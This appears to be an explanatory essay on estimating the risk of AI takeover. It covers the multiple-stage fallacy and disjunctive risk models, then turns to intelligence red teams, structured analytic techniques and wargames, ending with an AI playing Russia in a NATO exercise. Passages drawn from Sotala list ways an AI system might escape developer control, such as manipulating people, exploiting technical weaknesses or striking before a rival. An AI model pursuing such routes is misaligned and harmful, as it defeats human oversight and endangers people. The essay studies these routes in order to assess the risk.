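In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump a 50% chance at each stage, or about 2% overall. After Trump had passed the first four, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky uses the case to argue that people can make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough stages.

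He blames three errors. People estimate the probability of later stages without assuming that the earlier ones have already happened. They overlook other ways of reaching a stage. They also prefer middling probabilities, so each added stage lowers the overall probability.

The shared-ability version of the example shows how large the first error can be. An analyst who multiplies four 20% chances together gets 0.16%, when the correct answer is 13%. The 20% is right for each obstacle alone, but too low for the last three once the adversary has passed the first. The version with three workarounds shows the second error. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* also finds this error in Silver's list. His sixth stage was a fight at the party convention, which never took place because Trump won enough delegates beforehand.

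The third error comes from caution. Suppose an adversary's true chance of success is 98% at each of six steps, or 89% overall. An analyst who is reluctant to go above 90% for any step will estimate at most 53% overall. In the shared-ability version, the correct figures for the later obstacles are 81%, 90% and 90%. These seem too high next to the 20% for the first, and a careful analyst might well lower them.

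Multiplying the probabilities is still valid, provided that each one takes the earlier stages into account, and it need not give a low answer. Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, put 85%, 95% and 95% on the same three premises and got 77%, where Carlsmith had got 5%. Soares thought even 77% was probably too low, partly because of the multiple-stage fallacy.

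Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, defends the method. Yudkowsky had attacked Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman replied that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps. He agreed that it is hard to fully imagine a world in which several unlikely things have already happened. But he pointed out that two examples can't show whether a method usually fails, and that businesses use this one quite successfully to predict how many people will become customers.

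Businesses can measure the conditional probabilities by counting how many of the people who reached one step went on to the next. Analysts of AI takeover have to guess them, because nobody has reached even the first step. The business example therefore supports the arithmetic, but it is little evidence of how well people guess the probabilities.

The superforecasters' estimates provide a small piece of evidence on that. According to Carlsmith, multiplying their median estimates for the six premises gives 0.2%, but their median estimate for all six together was 1%. Yudkowsky's argument implies a gap in this direction. The gap could also arise because multiplying the medians for separate questions need not give the median of people's overall answers.

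A more recent dispute concerns a calculation by Bentham's Bulldog, a philosophy blogger. He gave a 90% chance that people will build superintelligent agents, a 30% chance that ordinary training will fail to make them safe, and a 30% chance that better methods will fail too. He gave a 40% chance that people won't shut the systems down after near misses, and an 80% chance that the systems could defeat humanity. The product is 2.6%. He knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and said he had conditioned each step on the ones before.

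Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replies that someone can say this without having done it. If ordinary training fails, that is some evidence that the problem is hard, and so that better methods will fail too. Raising the second of the two 30% figures to 60% to reflect this would double the result to 5.2%. Whether 30% already allows for it is a matter of judgement.

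Harms also says the list leaves out other ways for things to go badly, such as people misusing a system that does what they want. Misuse would add to the risk of catastrophe but not of AI takeover, and Bentham's Bulldog counts it separately, at 8%. Another of Harms's examples, gradual loss of power to AI systems, could count as takeover if the systems were actively seeking that power.

Splitting an outcome into stages can also exaggerate the danger. Harms imagines someone who divides humanity's survival over the next hundred years into single years and gives each a modest-sounding 99%. Together, these imply a 63% chance that AI kills everyone. This is a problem for *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (Soares, 2022), which argues that most possible outcomes are ruin and that survival means keeping to a narrow course. If survival needs many things to go right, their chances may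 be linked, just as the obstacles were. A competent government, for example, might help with several of them.

A sceptic can add stages by mistaking gaps in an argument for obstacles. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, lists many gaps in the usual case for AI risk, but warns that a gap is "not necessarily unfillable". Giving each of ten gaps a 50% chance of being filled and multiplying would produce about 0.1%. But a gap is something the analyst doesn't yet know, and a single discovery might fill several.

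### Many routes or one detailed story

*Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (Sotala, 2018) takes the opposite approach and looks for alternatives. It argues that discussion has focused too much on one story, in which an AI system becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. A disjunctive case has the form "A or B or C could happen", where any one would be enough for a catastrophe.

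One obstacle is getting out of the developer's control. Sotala suggests that a system might manipulate people or exploit a technical weakness. Its owners might also release it on purpose, because competitors are doing the same, because they trust it, or because they are desperate. Or it might stay officially confined and only give advice, which a company always follows because the advice has never been wrong.

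These alternatives support the version of the example with several workarounds and weaken the version in which failures lead to exposure. If a company releases a system for commercial reasons, the system has made no attempt that anyone could detect. But the company decides whether to release it, so the adversary can't simply try this workaround when another fails. The alternatives also aren't independent, since a company that trusts its system is more likely both to release it and to follow its advice.

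Sotala also gives a reason why the risk of exposure might not deter an AI system. If a rival system might act first, acting now on a slim chance could be better than waiting. Many such attempts would fail, but some could still do enormous damage, so the argument covers catastrophes with ten million or more deaths as well as takeovers. Adding up all of these possibilities would therefore not give the probability of takeover.

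The EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* points out that purely "and" and purely "or" models are both simplifications. For example, a disaster might happen if two conditions both hold, or if a third holds alone. The version with three workarounds also mixes the two forms, because the adversary must pass every obstacle ("and") but needs only one workaround to succeed for each ("or").

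People who doubt takeover scenarios often reply that detailed stories lead readers into the conjunction fallacy, the error of judging a combination of events to be more probable than one of those events alone. "A burglar robs the office" must be at least as likely as "a burglar gets hired as the cleaner, copies the key and robs the office", but the second can seem more believable because it explains how the robbery happens. Sotala agrees that critics are right to object to very specific scenarios with "lots of burdensome details", and offers the list of alternatives partly to answer them.

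In the example with three workarounds for each of four obstacles, there are 3⁴, or 81, combinations of one workaround per obstacle. A story that describes one combination has a 0.16% chance of working as told, while the chance that at least one of the 81 would work is 5.7%. Someone who concludes from the story that takeover is likely overestimates the risk. But a critic who proves that one of its workarounds is impossible only reduces the overall chance from 5.7% to 4.2%, because the adversary still has two other ways past that obstacle.

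## How do intelligence red teams work, and do they improve judgement?

Intelligence agencies have been trying for more than fifty years to stop their analysts from underestimating opponents. One method is the red team, which in intelligence work usually argues on paper rather than trying to break into a real building or network. Its members challenge a written assessment or describe a situation as the opponent would see it. Much of this practice goes back to a surprise attack in October 1973.

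### The war Egypt was not supposed to start

On 6 October 1973, the Jewish holy day of Yom Kippur, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. Israel won militarily after 19 days, but more than 2,600 of its soldiers died. It had not called up its reserves in time because its military intelligence directorate, Aman, had rated war unlikely.

Aman's analysts relied on a theory that Israelis later called "the conception". They believed that Egypt wanted to retake a large part of Sinai, which Israel had captured in 1967, but would not attack until it had the advanced strike aircraft or missiles it needed to offset the Israeli air force and hit targets deep inside Israel. They also believed that Syria would not attack without Egypt. The theory rested on good intelligence, and events seemed to have confirmed it several times.

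Israel's air superiority was a real obstacle, but in 1972 Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, settled on a way around it. He would fight a limited war with the weapons he already had, taking a small part of Sinai under the cover of ground-based air defences to start a political process that would return the rest. Aman's analysts were right that Egypt couldn't win the war they had in mind, but they hadn't checked whether Israel's air superiority also ruled out other plans.

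They also had plenty of warnings. King Hussein of Jordan told Israel's prime minister that an attack was coming, Egyptian and Syrian forces massed near the borders, and the families of Soviet advisers suddenly left Syria. Analysts interpreted most of this to fit the theory, as exercises or as Syrian fear of an Israeli attack. American analysts reasoned similarly. On the day of the attack, the CIA wrote in its daily bulletin that a military initiative made little sense for Egypt, and that for Syria's president "a military adventure now would be suicidal".

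Aman's director, Eli Ze'ira, told the official inquiry that he had counted on secret sources inside Egypt to show him if his analysts were wrong. These included listening devices that Israel's leaders saw as an insurance policy against surprise. The devices ran for only a few hours, several days before the war, and picked up nothing unusual. According to historians and former officers, Ze'ira refused to switch them on earlier because he didn't think an attack was imminent and didn't want to put them at risk. Ze'ira disputed this. If his critics are right, he decided whether to use the devices based on the same assessment they were supposed to test.

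The intelligence heads of Israel's navy and of its Northern Command, which faced Syria, correctly concluded from the enemy's movements that it was preparing for war. But Israel had no reliable way for people who disagreed with the theory to be heard, and these assessments did not reach Aman's leaders.

Four years later, Aman made the opposite mistake. When Sadat flew to Israel in 1977 to begin peace talks, Aman's analysts still thought the visit might be part of a deception plan.

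### Israel's devil's advocates

The inquiry recommended ending Aman's monopoly on national assessments and creating a mechanism for critical thinking. Aman set up a review department, which became known as the Devil's Advocate, after the official the Catholic Church appointed to argue against candidates for sainthood.

Kuperwasser, who headed Aman's research division until 2006, describes the office in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (2007). The office's job was to criticise his own analysts. It employed experienced officers whom the analysts respected, and they regularly wrote papers arguing against the official assessments. These papers went straight to Aman's director and all the major decision makers. The office also wrote about sudden changes for the worse that the defence establishment thought unlikely.

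Any analyst could also write a "different opinion" memo criticising their own department's conclusions. Kuperwasser says that senior officers did not hold these memos against anyone, but that analysts rarely wrote them. He suggests this may be because the official assessment already included their views. Analysts may also have doubted that dissent was as safe as their superiors believed.

INSS's *Intelligence Supervision* reviews a 2023 book by three Israeli specialists that describes the office less favourably. The office was founded to "shock, upset, shake, and destabilize", which strained its relations with the analysts it criticised. Its staff didn't always know all the details of a case, so analysts could dismiss them as troublesome and not thorough enough. Its influence depended heavily on how much Aman's director trusted its head. Attempts to create similar offices in the Mossad and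 the Shin Bet, Israel's foreign and domestic security services, failed.

The book argues that people should judge the office by whether it makes analysts compete over how to interpret the evidence, not by whether it turns out to be right. This is partly fair, because if the official view is right nine times out of ten, an office that always argues the opposite will be wrong nine times out of ten, however useful its questions are. But this standard also makes it hard to tell a useful office from a useless one.

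The office still existed in 2023, when Hamas surprised Israel again by attacking from Gaza. *Who Should Provide Israel with Strategic Warning* (Roll, 2025) notes that the Israeli army published its internal review of that failure in February 2025. The attack shows that having a devil's advocate doesn't guarantee that a country will avoid surprise, but one failure can't show that the office was useless, since nobody knows how many errors it had prevented.

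### Why the CIA's attempt failed

William Colby had been director of the CIA for a month when the 1973 war began. He soon told Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state, that American intelligence needed an "automatic challenge" to its consensus. His staff predicted that everyone would want such a mechanism but would disagree about the details.

They spent most of 1974 on a proposal and interviewed current and former intelligence managers for it. Most of the managers opposed a permanent devil's advocate. Some said that analysts should argue out their differences while drafting a paper, before they had settled on a conclusion. Others expected the role to push people into extreme positions, because everyone would know they were acting. One asked what policymakers could do with a contrary view that the agency had no reason to believe. George Carver, who oversaw the officers responsible for national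 estimates, accepted that majorities are sometimes wrong but objected that it would be rash to assume they always are.

Richard Shryock, who had led the review of the 1973 failure, thought a challenger was valuable for offering a different perspective, not superior knowledge. He saw the challenger's job as reminding experts that they might have overlooked or unconsciously suppressed something important.

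The compromise plan that reached Colby in February 1975 called for a senior officer to act as devil's advocate only on papers that were unusually important, clearly controversial, or likely to do serious damage if wrong. There is no known record of Colby acting on it.

Several of the managers' objections were sound, but the planners had also asked them to approve a scheme for challenging their own work. According to the proposal, the options managers found most acceptable were those least likely to have any real effect. The CIA got a lasting version only after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Within two days, its director, George Tenet, ordered a small "Red Cell". It worked outside the main analytical offices, and its papers were meant to provoke thought rather than give authoritative assessments. Like the Israeli office, it had the support of the person in charge.

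### Four techniques and the work each one requires

Intelligence agencies also teach structured analytic techniques, step-by-step methods that make analysts set out their reasoning. After the September 11 attacks and the mistaken assessments of Iraq's weapons, a 2004 US law required their use. Four of these techniques are relevant to workarounds, though some require a more determined search for one than others. The 1973 case shows the differences, although good questions are easy to write once the answer is known.

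In a **key assumptions check**, the analyst writes down the main conclusion and every assumption it needs. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a 2016 RAND report by Artner, Girven and Bruce, describes a CIA paper built around such a check. The CIA analysts listed four assumptions and gave the evidence for and against each, the gaps in that evidence, their confidence in the assumption, and what would follow if it were false. They also asked whether any assumption had once been true but no longer was.

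That last question could have helped Aman, whose view of Egypt's aims had been out of date since 1972. But someone would first have had to notice that "Egypt wants a large part of Sinai" was an assumption. The check produces a list of weak points where analysts could look for workarounds, but it doesn't require them to look. They can mark a point "low confidence" and go no further.

**Devil's advocacy** requires someone to make the best case against the agreed view. Colby's staff considered a version in which the advocate would search earlier papers for loopholes and weak points, to force a fresh look at the main judgements. The resulting counter-argument doesn't have to include a workaround. In 1973, an advocate could have argued that the departure of the Soviet families had no innocent explanation, and Aman could have replied that Egypt still had no answer to the Israeli air force. To make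 the advocate look for workarounds, the organiser has to require an explanation of how the opponent would succeed.

In red team analysis, the team writes in the first person as the adversary, setting out what it would do and why. IrregularChat Wiki's *Structured Analytic Techniques (SATs)*, which summarises a 2015 textbook, describes a related exercise called "red hat" analysis. It begins by gathering people who know the adversary or its surroundings. They write down, without discussion, what the adversary would consider before acting, and then group the ideas into themes.

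A team writing as Sadat might have begun, "I cannot defeat the Israeli air force, so what can I gain without defeating it?" This is a workaround search, because the writer has to plan around the obstacle. But the plan can only be as good as the team's understanding of the adversary. Aman's analysts had described Sadat as weak and incompetent in 1970, so they might have written a timid memo in his name. The role-thinking experiments mentioned earlier are another reason not to expect too much from imagination alone.

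Writing as the adversary can also mislead the reader. Artner and colleagues found an intelligence paper that presented scenarios from a foreign government's point of view, and they couldn't tell whether that government was considering those scenarios or the analysts had made them up.

In **"what if" analysis**, the analyst assumes an event has already happened and works backwards to explain how. In one example, analysts from several US agencies assumed an unwelcome event had occurred and described what might trigger it, what would affect its timing, who might carry it out, and what targets and methods they might choose. They did not estimate how likely the event was.

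For 1973, the question would be "Egyptian troops are holding the east bank of the Suez Canal, so why didn't the Israeli air force stop them?" To answer it, an analyst has to find a way the Egyptians could have got round the air force. For a takeover scenario, an analyst might assume that an AI system has been earning money for a year without anyone noticing, then explain how it did so.

Of the four techniques, "what if" analysis therefore searches most directly for workarounds, but it is also the easiest to misuse. The analyst must produce a route even if no realistic one exists, so someone still has to check whether the specified adversary could follow it.

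### Accuracy

A fifth technique, Richards Heuer's analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), has been tested the most closely. The analyst makes a table with the possible explanations as columns and the pieces of evidence as rows, then rates how consistent each piece is with each explanation, from −2 to 2. The analyst adds up only the negative scores for each explanation and chooses the one with the least evidence against it.

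*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) gives an example of the odd results ACH can produce. Five pieces of evidence score 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2 for explanation A, and 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1 for explanation B. ACH ranks B above A because it counts only the evidence against each explanation, which leaves out the four pieces that strongly support A.

They tested the technique on 50 British intelligence analysts, who had an average of 14 months' experience. A random half were trained in ACH and used it, while the other half worked however they liked. Everyone judged which of four fictional tribes a man belonged to, using the size of each tribe and 12 facts about him, such as his age and languages. The researchers calculated the correct probabilities, treating the 12 facts as independent within each tribe.

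| Measure | With ACH | Without ACH | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in each probability, in percentage points | 26 | 21 | 0 |
| Total of the four probabilities | 177% | 154% | 100% |
| Match with the correct ranking of the tribes (correlation) | 0.29 | 0.24 | 1 |
| Match with how useful each fact really was (correlation) | 0.68 | 0.17 | 1 |

Only the last difference was statistically significant. ACH helped analysts see which facts mattered, but it didn't make their answers more accurate. Random guesses would have had an average error of 33 points, so neither group did very well. The totals show that intelligence analysts are prone to the unpacking effect. When the same analysts judged only whether the man was friendly or hostile, their two answers added up to roughly 100%.

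Simple arithmetic worked better than the technique. If an analyst gives four probabilities of 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, they add up to 120% instead of 100%, so the researchers would subtract five points from each. This kind of correction reduced the average error by 35%. Averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts brought the total reduction to 61%, and averaging groups of two or three gave much of the benefit. Part of the gain from averaging came from smoothing out extreme answers, since it also reduced the error of random guesses.

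We can learn much more from the experiment about weighing evidence than about finding workarounds, because the analysts had a complete list of tribes and could assume the man had told the truth. Averaging has the same limit, because it can't add a route that everyone left out.

Earlier reviewers were more positive about ACH. Stephen Coulthart's dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, evaluated 12 techniques using a random sample of more than 2,000 studies and found moderate to strong evidence for three: ACH, brainstorming and devil's advocacy. Mandel and colleagues reject a similar verdict on ACH that Coulthart published in 2017, because the studies behind it were small, often lacked proper control groups and almost never measured accuracy. In one of those studies, ACH reduced confirmation bias (the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes) in non-analysts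 but not in analysts. Their criticism is convincing on ACH, and later experiments have not strengthened the case for it. The evidence for brainstorming and devil's advocacy has held up better.

Other tests of accuracy gave mixed results. Artner and colleagues cite a study from 2000 in which structured hypothesis testing clearly improved military analysts' accuracy in one experiment but had little effect in another. They also cite Tetlock's scenario exercise, which made forecasters less accurate. Heuer and Randolph Pherson reply that agencies use scenarios to prepare policymakers for several futures, not to predict which will happen. That is a reasonable use, but by defending scenarios this way they concede the point about accuracy.

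### The number of possibilities considered

The case for structured techniques is stronger if their purpose is to make analysts consider more possibilities. Artner and colleagues read 63 papers from US intelligence agencies in three small samples. Six of the 29 papers in the first sample visibly used a structured technique, as did 4 of 14 in the second and 8 of 20 in the third. Those 18 papers generally covered a wider range of outcomes than the rest, which tended to assume that current trends would continue.

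This is weaker evidence than it sounds. Ten of the 18 papers used alternative scenarios, and a paper built on several scenarios will cover several outcomes almost by definition. Authors who were inclined to consider alternatives may also have been more likely to choose a technique. The reviewers did not check whether any of the papers turned out to be right, and they described the study as a trial run for a larger one. Only one paper used a key assumptions check, and only one used a "what if" exercise, so the study provides very little evidence about the techniques most useful for finding workarounds.

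In Coulthart's survey of 80 analysts at one US agency, one in three said they never used the techniques. The survey found no link between time pressure and use, although analysts often complain that the techniques take too long. Analysts were more likely to use them if they had been trained in them or believed they were worthwhile.

In brainstorming studies, people who work alone and then pool their ideas usually produce more distinct ideas than the same number of people talking in a group. Coulthart's review also found that face-to-face collaboration reduced creativity, and his small experiment with 21 students had the same result. People looking for workarounds should therefore write down their own before they hear anyone else's.

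### Assigned and authentic dissent

In 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and two colleagues compared devil's advocates, who are assigned the case they argue, with authentic dissenters, who believe theirs. Artner and colleagues cite this work among studies finding that devil's advocacy doesn't necessarily make people re-examine their assumptions, and sometimes makes them more confident in the view they already preferred. A group may feel that it has dealt with the objections once an assigned critic has voiced them. Colby's managers had also worried that assigned dissent would be artificial.

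This need not contradict the evidence in favour of devil's advocacy, because an assigned critic may be better than no critic but worse than one who sincerely disagrees. Coulthart's review found that conflict tends to improve the quality of analysis, which is consistent with either kind of critic helping.

Authentic dissent has problems too. An organisation can't order someone to disagree sincerely, and in 1973 the sincere dissenters had no effect because their views didn't reach the people in charge. The Israeli office's dissent was assigned, but it went directly to those people. An organisation can combine sincerity with access by finding someone who already doubts the agreed view and giving them the same direct route.

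Sincere dissenters are easy to find in debates about AI takeover, since researchers disagree strongly about which obstacles would hold. Someone who thinks an obstacle would fail can describe a way around it, and someone who thinks it would hold can look for a flaw in that route. Either may still be wrong, and committed critics can use the exercise to attack people they disagree with, as one panel did in the CIA's 1976 Team B exercise. The organiser should therefore ask each of them for a specific route or a specific flaw that others can check.

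## What do wargames find that solitary analysis misses?

Someone who writes a memo as the opponent still has to guess how everyone else would react to each move. In a wargame, other people decide how to react. The economist Thomas Schelling thought this gave games the one advantage that analysis can't match.

In his 1987 essay "The Role of War Games and Exercises", Schelling saw only one reason in principle why ordinary analysis couldn't produce the same insights as wargames, which is that nobody can list the things that would never occur to them. He called this an "impossibility theorem". He granted that games have other benefits, such as holding people's attention and letting officials try out policies they wouldn't want to propose seriously. The economics blog Conversable Economist reprints the argument.

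An analyst working alone writes the moves for both sides, so the imagined opponent can use only workarounds the analyst has already thought of. A second player will think of different ones. This player wants to win and will lose if they find nothing, so they have a reason to keep looking after a colleague reviewing the plan might have decided it looked sound. Each move also changes the situation and may suggest a reply that neither player would have considered beforehand.

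The second player has blind spots too, and adds less if they share the analyst's training. A single game also covers few of the possibilities. If players choose among five options at each of six moves, there are 15,625 possible games, and a session explores only one. A workaround that players find is worth investigating, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that none exists.

### How a wargame runs

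Most wargames have a Blue side, usually the organisers' own, and a Red side that plays the opponent. Umpires or a control team run everything else, including the reactions of neutral countries.

*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a game that George Mason University's National Security Institute ran in November 2025. It was fairly typical, except that an AI system played Russia. In the scenario, Russia has anchored a drilling platform in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard, with a naval escort. Fifteen defence attachés and senior officers from 12 NATO countries played Blue. Both sides received the same briefing, which the organisers had deliberately left incomplete, and made their opening moves simultaneously. At each later turn, the countries wrote down their own priorities, then had 30 minutes to agree on a joint response by majority. If they couldn't agree, the alliance did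 nothing that turn, though individual countries could still act. Between some turns, a gamemaster introduced new developments.

In many games each side also hides its forces and plans from the other, and learns only what its scouts or spies could plausibly discover. When the sides clash, the umpires decide what happens using rules, dice, a computer simulation or their own judgement. In the after-action review, the players explain what they were trying to do and why. Blue may learn only then about a Red move it had missed, or why Red didn't believe Blue's promises.

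In a game about the guard's office, the umpire would have to decide how carefully the firm checks a cleaner's references, which the guard may never have thought about.

### Played and scripted adversaries

Wargaming gives leaders practice against "an active, thinking adversary", according to Appleget, Kline and Burks. But in many exercises, the organisers script the adversary's moves before the exercise starts.

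A script can contain a clever workaround, but only one its author thought of, so Schelling's limit now applies to the author. It also can't respond to a defence that players invent during the exercise. If the guard starts checking references on the second day, a scripted burglar still hands in the same false ones, while a player in the burglar's role can pay a friend to answer the phone as his former employer, or give up on that job and try the window-cleaning contractor instead.

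Scripted adversaries are useful for training because every team faces the same test, so the organisers can compare results. But success against one shows only that a defence works against the moves in the script. A good response to a scripted AI incident is therefore not evidence that staff could stop an AI system that was adapting to them.

Plenty of exercises fall somewhere between the two. Red chooses its own moves until it does something inconvenient, and then the organisers forbid it.

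### Imagining the other side and acting it out

The best evidence that interaction adds something comes from two forecasting researchers, Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong. Their 2009 paper, *Role thinking*, tested the common advice to put yourself in the other person's shoes. Participants considered how each party in a real conflict would see the situation, then predicted what the parties decided. Across nine conflicts, the 27 naval postgraduates, whom the researchers counted as experts, were right 31% of the time, and the 103 second-year students 33%. Guessing would have been right 28% of the time.

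When groups of students role-played the people in the same nine conflicts and dealt with each other directly, their decisions matched the real ones 60% of the time. Green calls this method "simulated interaction".

Green (2002) explains the procedure in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*. Each participant gets one role and adopts it before reading about the conflict, because people interpret the same facts differently once they have a side. The participants then put on name badges, meet in character and improvise, typically for 30 to 60 minutes. In a nurses' pay dispute, for example, two students played management, two played the union and one played a mediator. If the two sides hadn't settled after 30 minutes, they had to accept the mediator's help, as the law at the time required. At the end, everyone chose the option on a list that best matched their group's decision.

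Green also compared the students with experts in game theory, the mathematical study of strategic decisions. His first study suggested that the experts did worse than the role-players, and critics replied that he might have picked conflicts that didn't suit the experts. Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, added three conflicts of kinds that game theorists had tried to predict. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions for all eight conflicts.

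| Conflict | Chance | Students' own judgement | Game theorists | Students acting it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists occupy a museum to demand state support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players demand 55% of clubs' revenue | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| An appliance maker asks a supermarket chain to sell its products | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| A telephone company tries to buy a smaller one | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
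| A steel company's managers argue over new plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| An employee disputes her pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria dispute the water of the Euphrates | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses strike over pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

The role-players predicted the outcomes of all eight conflicts more accurately than the game theorists. If neither method were better, that would happen by luck about once in 256 tries. The role-players' most common answer was right for seven of the eight conflicts, and the game theorists' for about three. Game theorists with more experience did no better, nor did those who spent longer on the task. Before hearing the results, 77 academics, students and practitioners gave guesses that favoured the game theorists, with a median of 50% accuracy for them and 40% for the role-players.

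*Role Playing* (Armstrong, 2001) describes an earlier experiment in which 48 pairs of people received the role descriptions for the museum or supermarket conflict and discussed the situation from the decision makers' point of view. Their predictions were almost identical to those of people who had seen no role descriptions. The groups that had to deal with another side made better predictions.

In a further conflict, the Panalba case, a drug company's directors had to respond to medical advice to withdraw a dangerous drug. They met without the regulator or any patients present. The real company did everything it could to prevent a ban, which game theorists predicted 84% of the time, compared with 76% for role-players and 34% for people using their own judgement. In *Assessing Game Theory, Role Playing, and Unaided Judgment*, Armstrong (2002) excluded the case because it involved no interaction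 between opposing parties. This lowered the game theorists' average from 37% to 28%. Green later excluded it too. Their reason is sensible, but they adopted it after seeing the results, and it removed the only conflict in which game theorists had predicted best.

### How far the experiments can be trusted

Eight or nine conflicts is a small sample, and they may not be typical. Armstrong acknowledges that researchers may choose cases whose outcomes surprised people, which would make experts look bad. Green checked for this by comparing the four conflicts that game theorists found easiest with the four they found hardest. Role-playing reduced errors by similar amounts in both groups (49% and 45%). Predicting conflicts that are still unresolved is a better safeguard, but Armstrong reports only one such test, a forecast of the 1982 American football strike that he published before the strike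 began. Role-players predicted the strike 60% of the time, compared with 27% for people giving opinions.

The game theorists may not have done their best work either. Green wrote to 558 of them for his first study and got predictions from 21. Those 21 weren't paid, and there is no sign that they built formal models. His results are therefore a fair test of consulting a game theorist, but weak evidence about how well game theory itself can predict.

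Participants might also have recognised the conflicts, since nearly all of them had already happened, but this is unlikely to explain a gap of 30 points. Green disguised the names, asked people whether they knew the case and, in the later study, excluded anyone who identified it correctly. Nobody recognised the three new conflicts. In the first study, one role-player recognised the steel company but didn't remember what it had decided.

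A more serious problem is that Green and Armstrong were testing a method they recommend. In *Embroiled in a conflict*, Green (2002) invited supporters of game theory to repeat the work. Three years later he knew of no comparison of these methods except his own and Armstrong's, and independent replications still seem to be missing. The size of the effect deserves some caution until another team has reproduced it.

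For anyone looking for workarounds, the experiments' biggest limit is that participants chose from a list of possible outcomes. The researchers had written the list, in most cases after the conflict was over, so nobody had to think of something new. The experiments show that interaction helps people predict which known option others will choose, but they don't test Schelling's claim that it reveals options nobody had considered. Armstrong suggests, but does not show, that role-players might find such outcomes if the list were left open.

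The method may also work less well when many parties are involved. Students at Washington and Lee University have long held mock conventions to predict presidential nominees. In the 12 contests that also had opinion polls, the convention and the polls were each right eight times.

Finally, every party in these conflicts was human. A student can play an angry nurse fairly well without training, because the two have a lot in common. In a game about AI takeover, someone has to play a system whose abilities and aims may be quite unlike their own, and these experiments did not test how well that works.

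### When organisers overrule the result

Surprising results are the main reason to play a game, but they are also the easiest to dismiss. In the late 1990s, executives at Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company, acted out how its rivals would behave in a new market. One of the company's managers told Green in an interview that the result was so far from what they believed that they ignored it, and that it turned out to be right, "as we were to find out to our cost". Such stories don't show how often games are right, because people remember them better than the ones in which they were right to ignore a game.

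The most famous case is the game Japan's navy played before the Battle of Midway in June 1942. *You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!* (Naval War College Museum, 2021) describes how the officer playing the Americans sent bombers from Midway to attack the Japanese carriers. The umpire rolled dice and got nine hits, enough to sink the carriers Akagi and Kaga. Rear Admiral Ugaki Matome thought this was absurd, because he didn't believe the Americans would be so aggressive and trusted the carriers to defend themselves. He overruled the umpire and reduced the number of hits. About a month later, the Americans sank both ships and two other carriers.

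The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Battle of Midway* gives a more damning account, in which the officer playing the Americans did exactly what their commander, Admiral Nimitz, later did, and the umpire ruled it "impossible". The two accounts disagree about who made the ruling and whether he rejected a dice roll or a whole plan.

Ugaki had reason to doubt the dice roll. In the real battle, bombers from Midway island didn't hit a single carrier. Aircraft from American carriers did the damage, and the Japanese didn't know those carriers were waiting north-east of the island. An umpire can reasonably correct an unlikely roll, but reducing the number of hits didn't settle what would happen if the Americans attacked first, a question the game had also raised.

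Sixty years later, the US military had a similar dispute on a much larger scale. Congress ordered Millennium Challenge 2002, a three-week exercise that cost $250 million, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Expeditionary Test*. The exercise was meant to test new ideas about how to fight. U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* describes more than two years of preparation, over 13,500 personnel at 25 locations, and a mix of live and simulated forces.

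Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the Red force. By most accounts he sent orders by motorcycle courier, so Blue could not learn them by intercepting radio messages. According to OODA Loop, he also attacked first, striking a fleet of 16 US ships early in the game. The simulation counted much of the fleet as sunk. The organisers then brought the ships back and restarted the game.

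The organisers defended the restart on practical grounds. Thousands of troops were in place for a fixed period, and if a force was eliminated at the start and sat idle for the remaining days, nobody would learn anything about the ideas the exercise was meant to test. This is a good reason to restart a game, but the early defeat is still worth examining.

The organisers' conduct after the restart is harder to defend. Van Riper said that officials ordered Red not to shoot down approaching aircraft, banned some of its weapons and made it reveal the positions of some of its units. He set out his objections in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), a secret report dated three days before the exercise ended, which the government partly declassified in 2024. He used the organisers' own criteria for judging the new ideas to argue that limits on Red's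 free play could affect the results. Joint Forces Command largely agreed in its final report, which conceded that "the end state was scripted" and that this ensured a Blue victory.

By then Red was following a script, so Blue's eventual victory was no evidence that the new ideas would work against a real opponent. Two wargaming teachers, one of whom had served on the red team, write in War on the Rocks' *Six Rules for Wargaming* that the command's credibility never recovered.

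It would be just as wrong to treat Van Riper's first strike as proof that a real fleet would have sunk. It happened once, in a simulation whose results depended on how the designers had modelled missiles and ship defences. The right response to such a move is to find out whether it would work, so the organisers need to keep a record of it even if they restart the game.

### AI systems as the opposing player

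Human opponents are expensive, and experts have limited time. An AI player can play hundreds of games at any hour. How good an adversary it makes depends partly on whether the aim is to imitate a particular opponent or to find moves that people have missed.

The George Mason game tested how well an AI could imitate a state adversary. ChatGPT 4.0, an old model by then, played Russia. Its instructions gave weights to Russian institutions and penalised moves that risked NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval or unrest at home. When Norway tried to board the drilling platform, the AI sent armed coastguard ships to block the way, protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic oil and released staged footage that made Norway look like the aggressor. This divided the attachés, some of whom wanted to press on while others feared losing the public argument.

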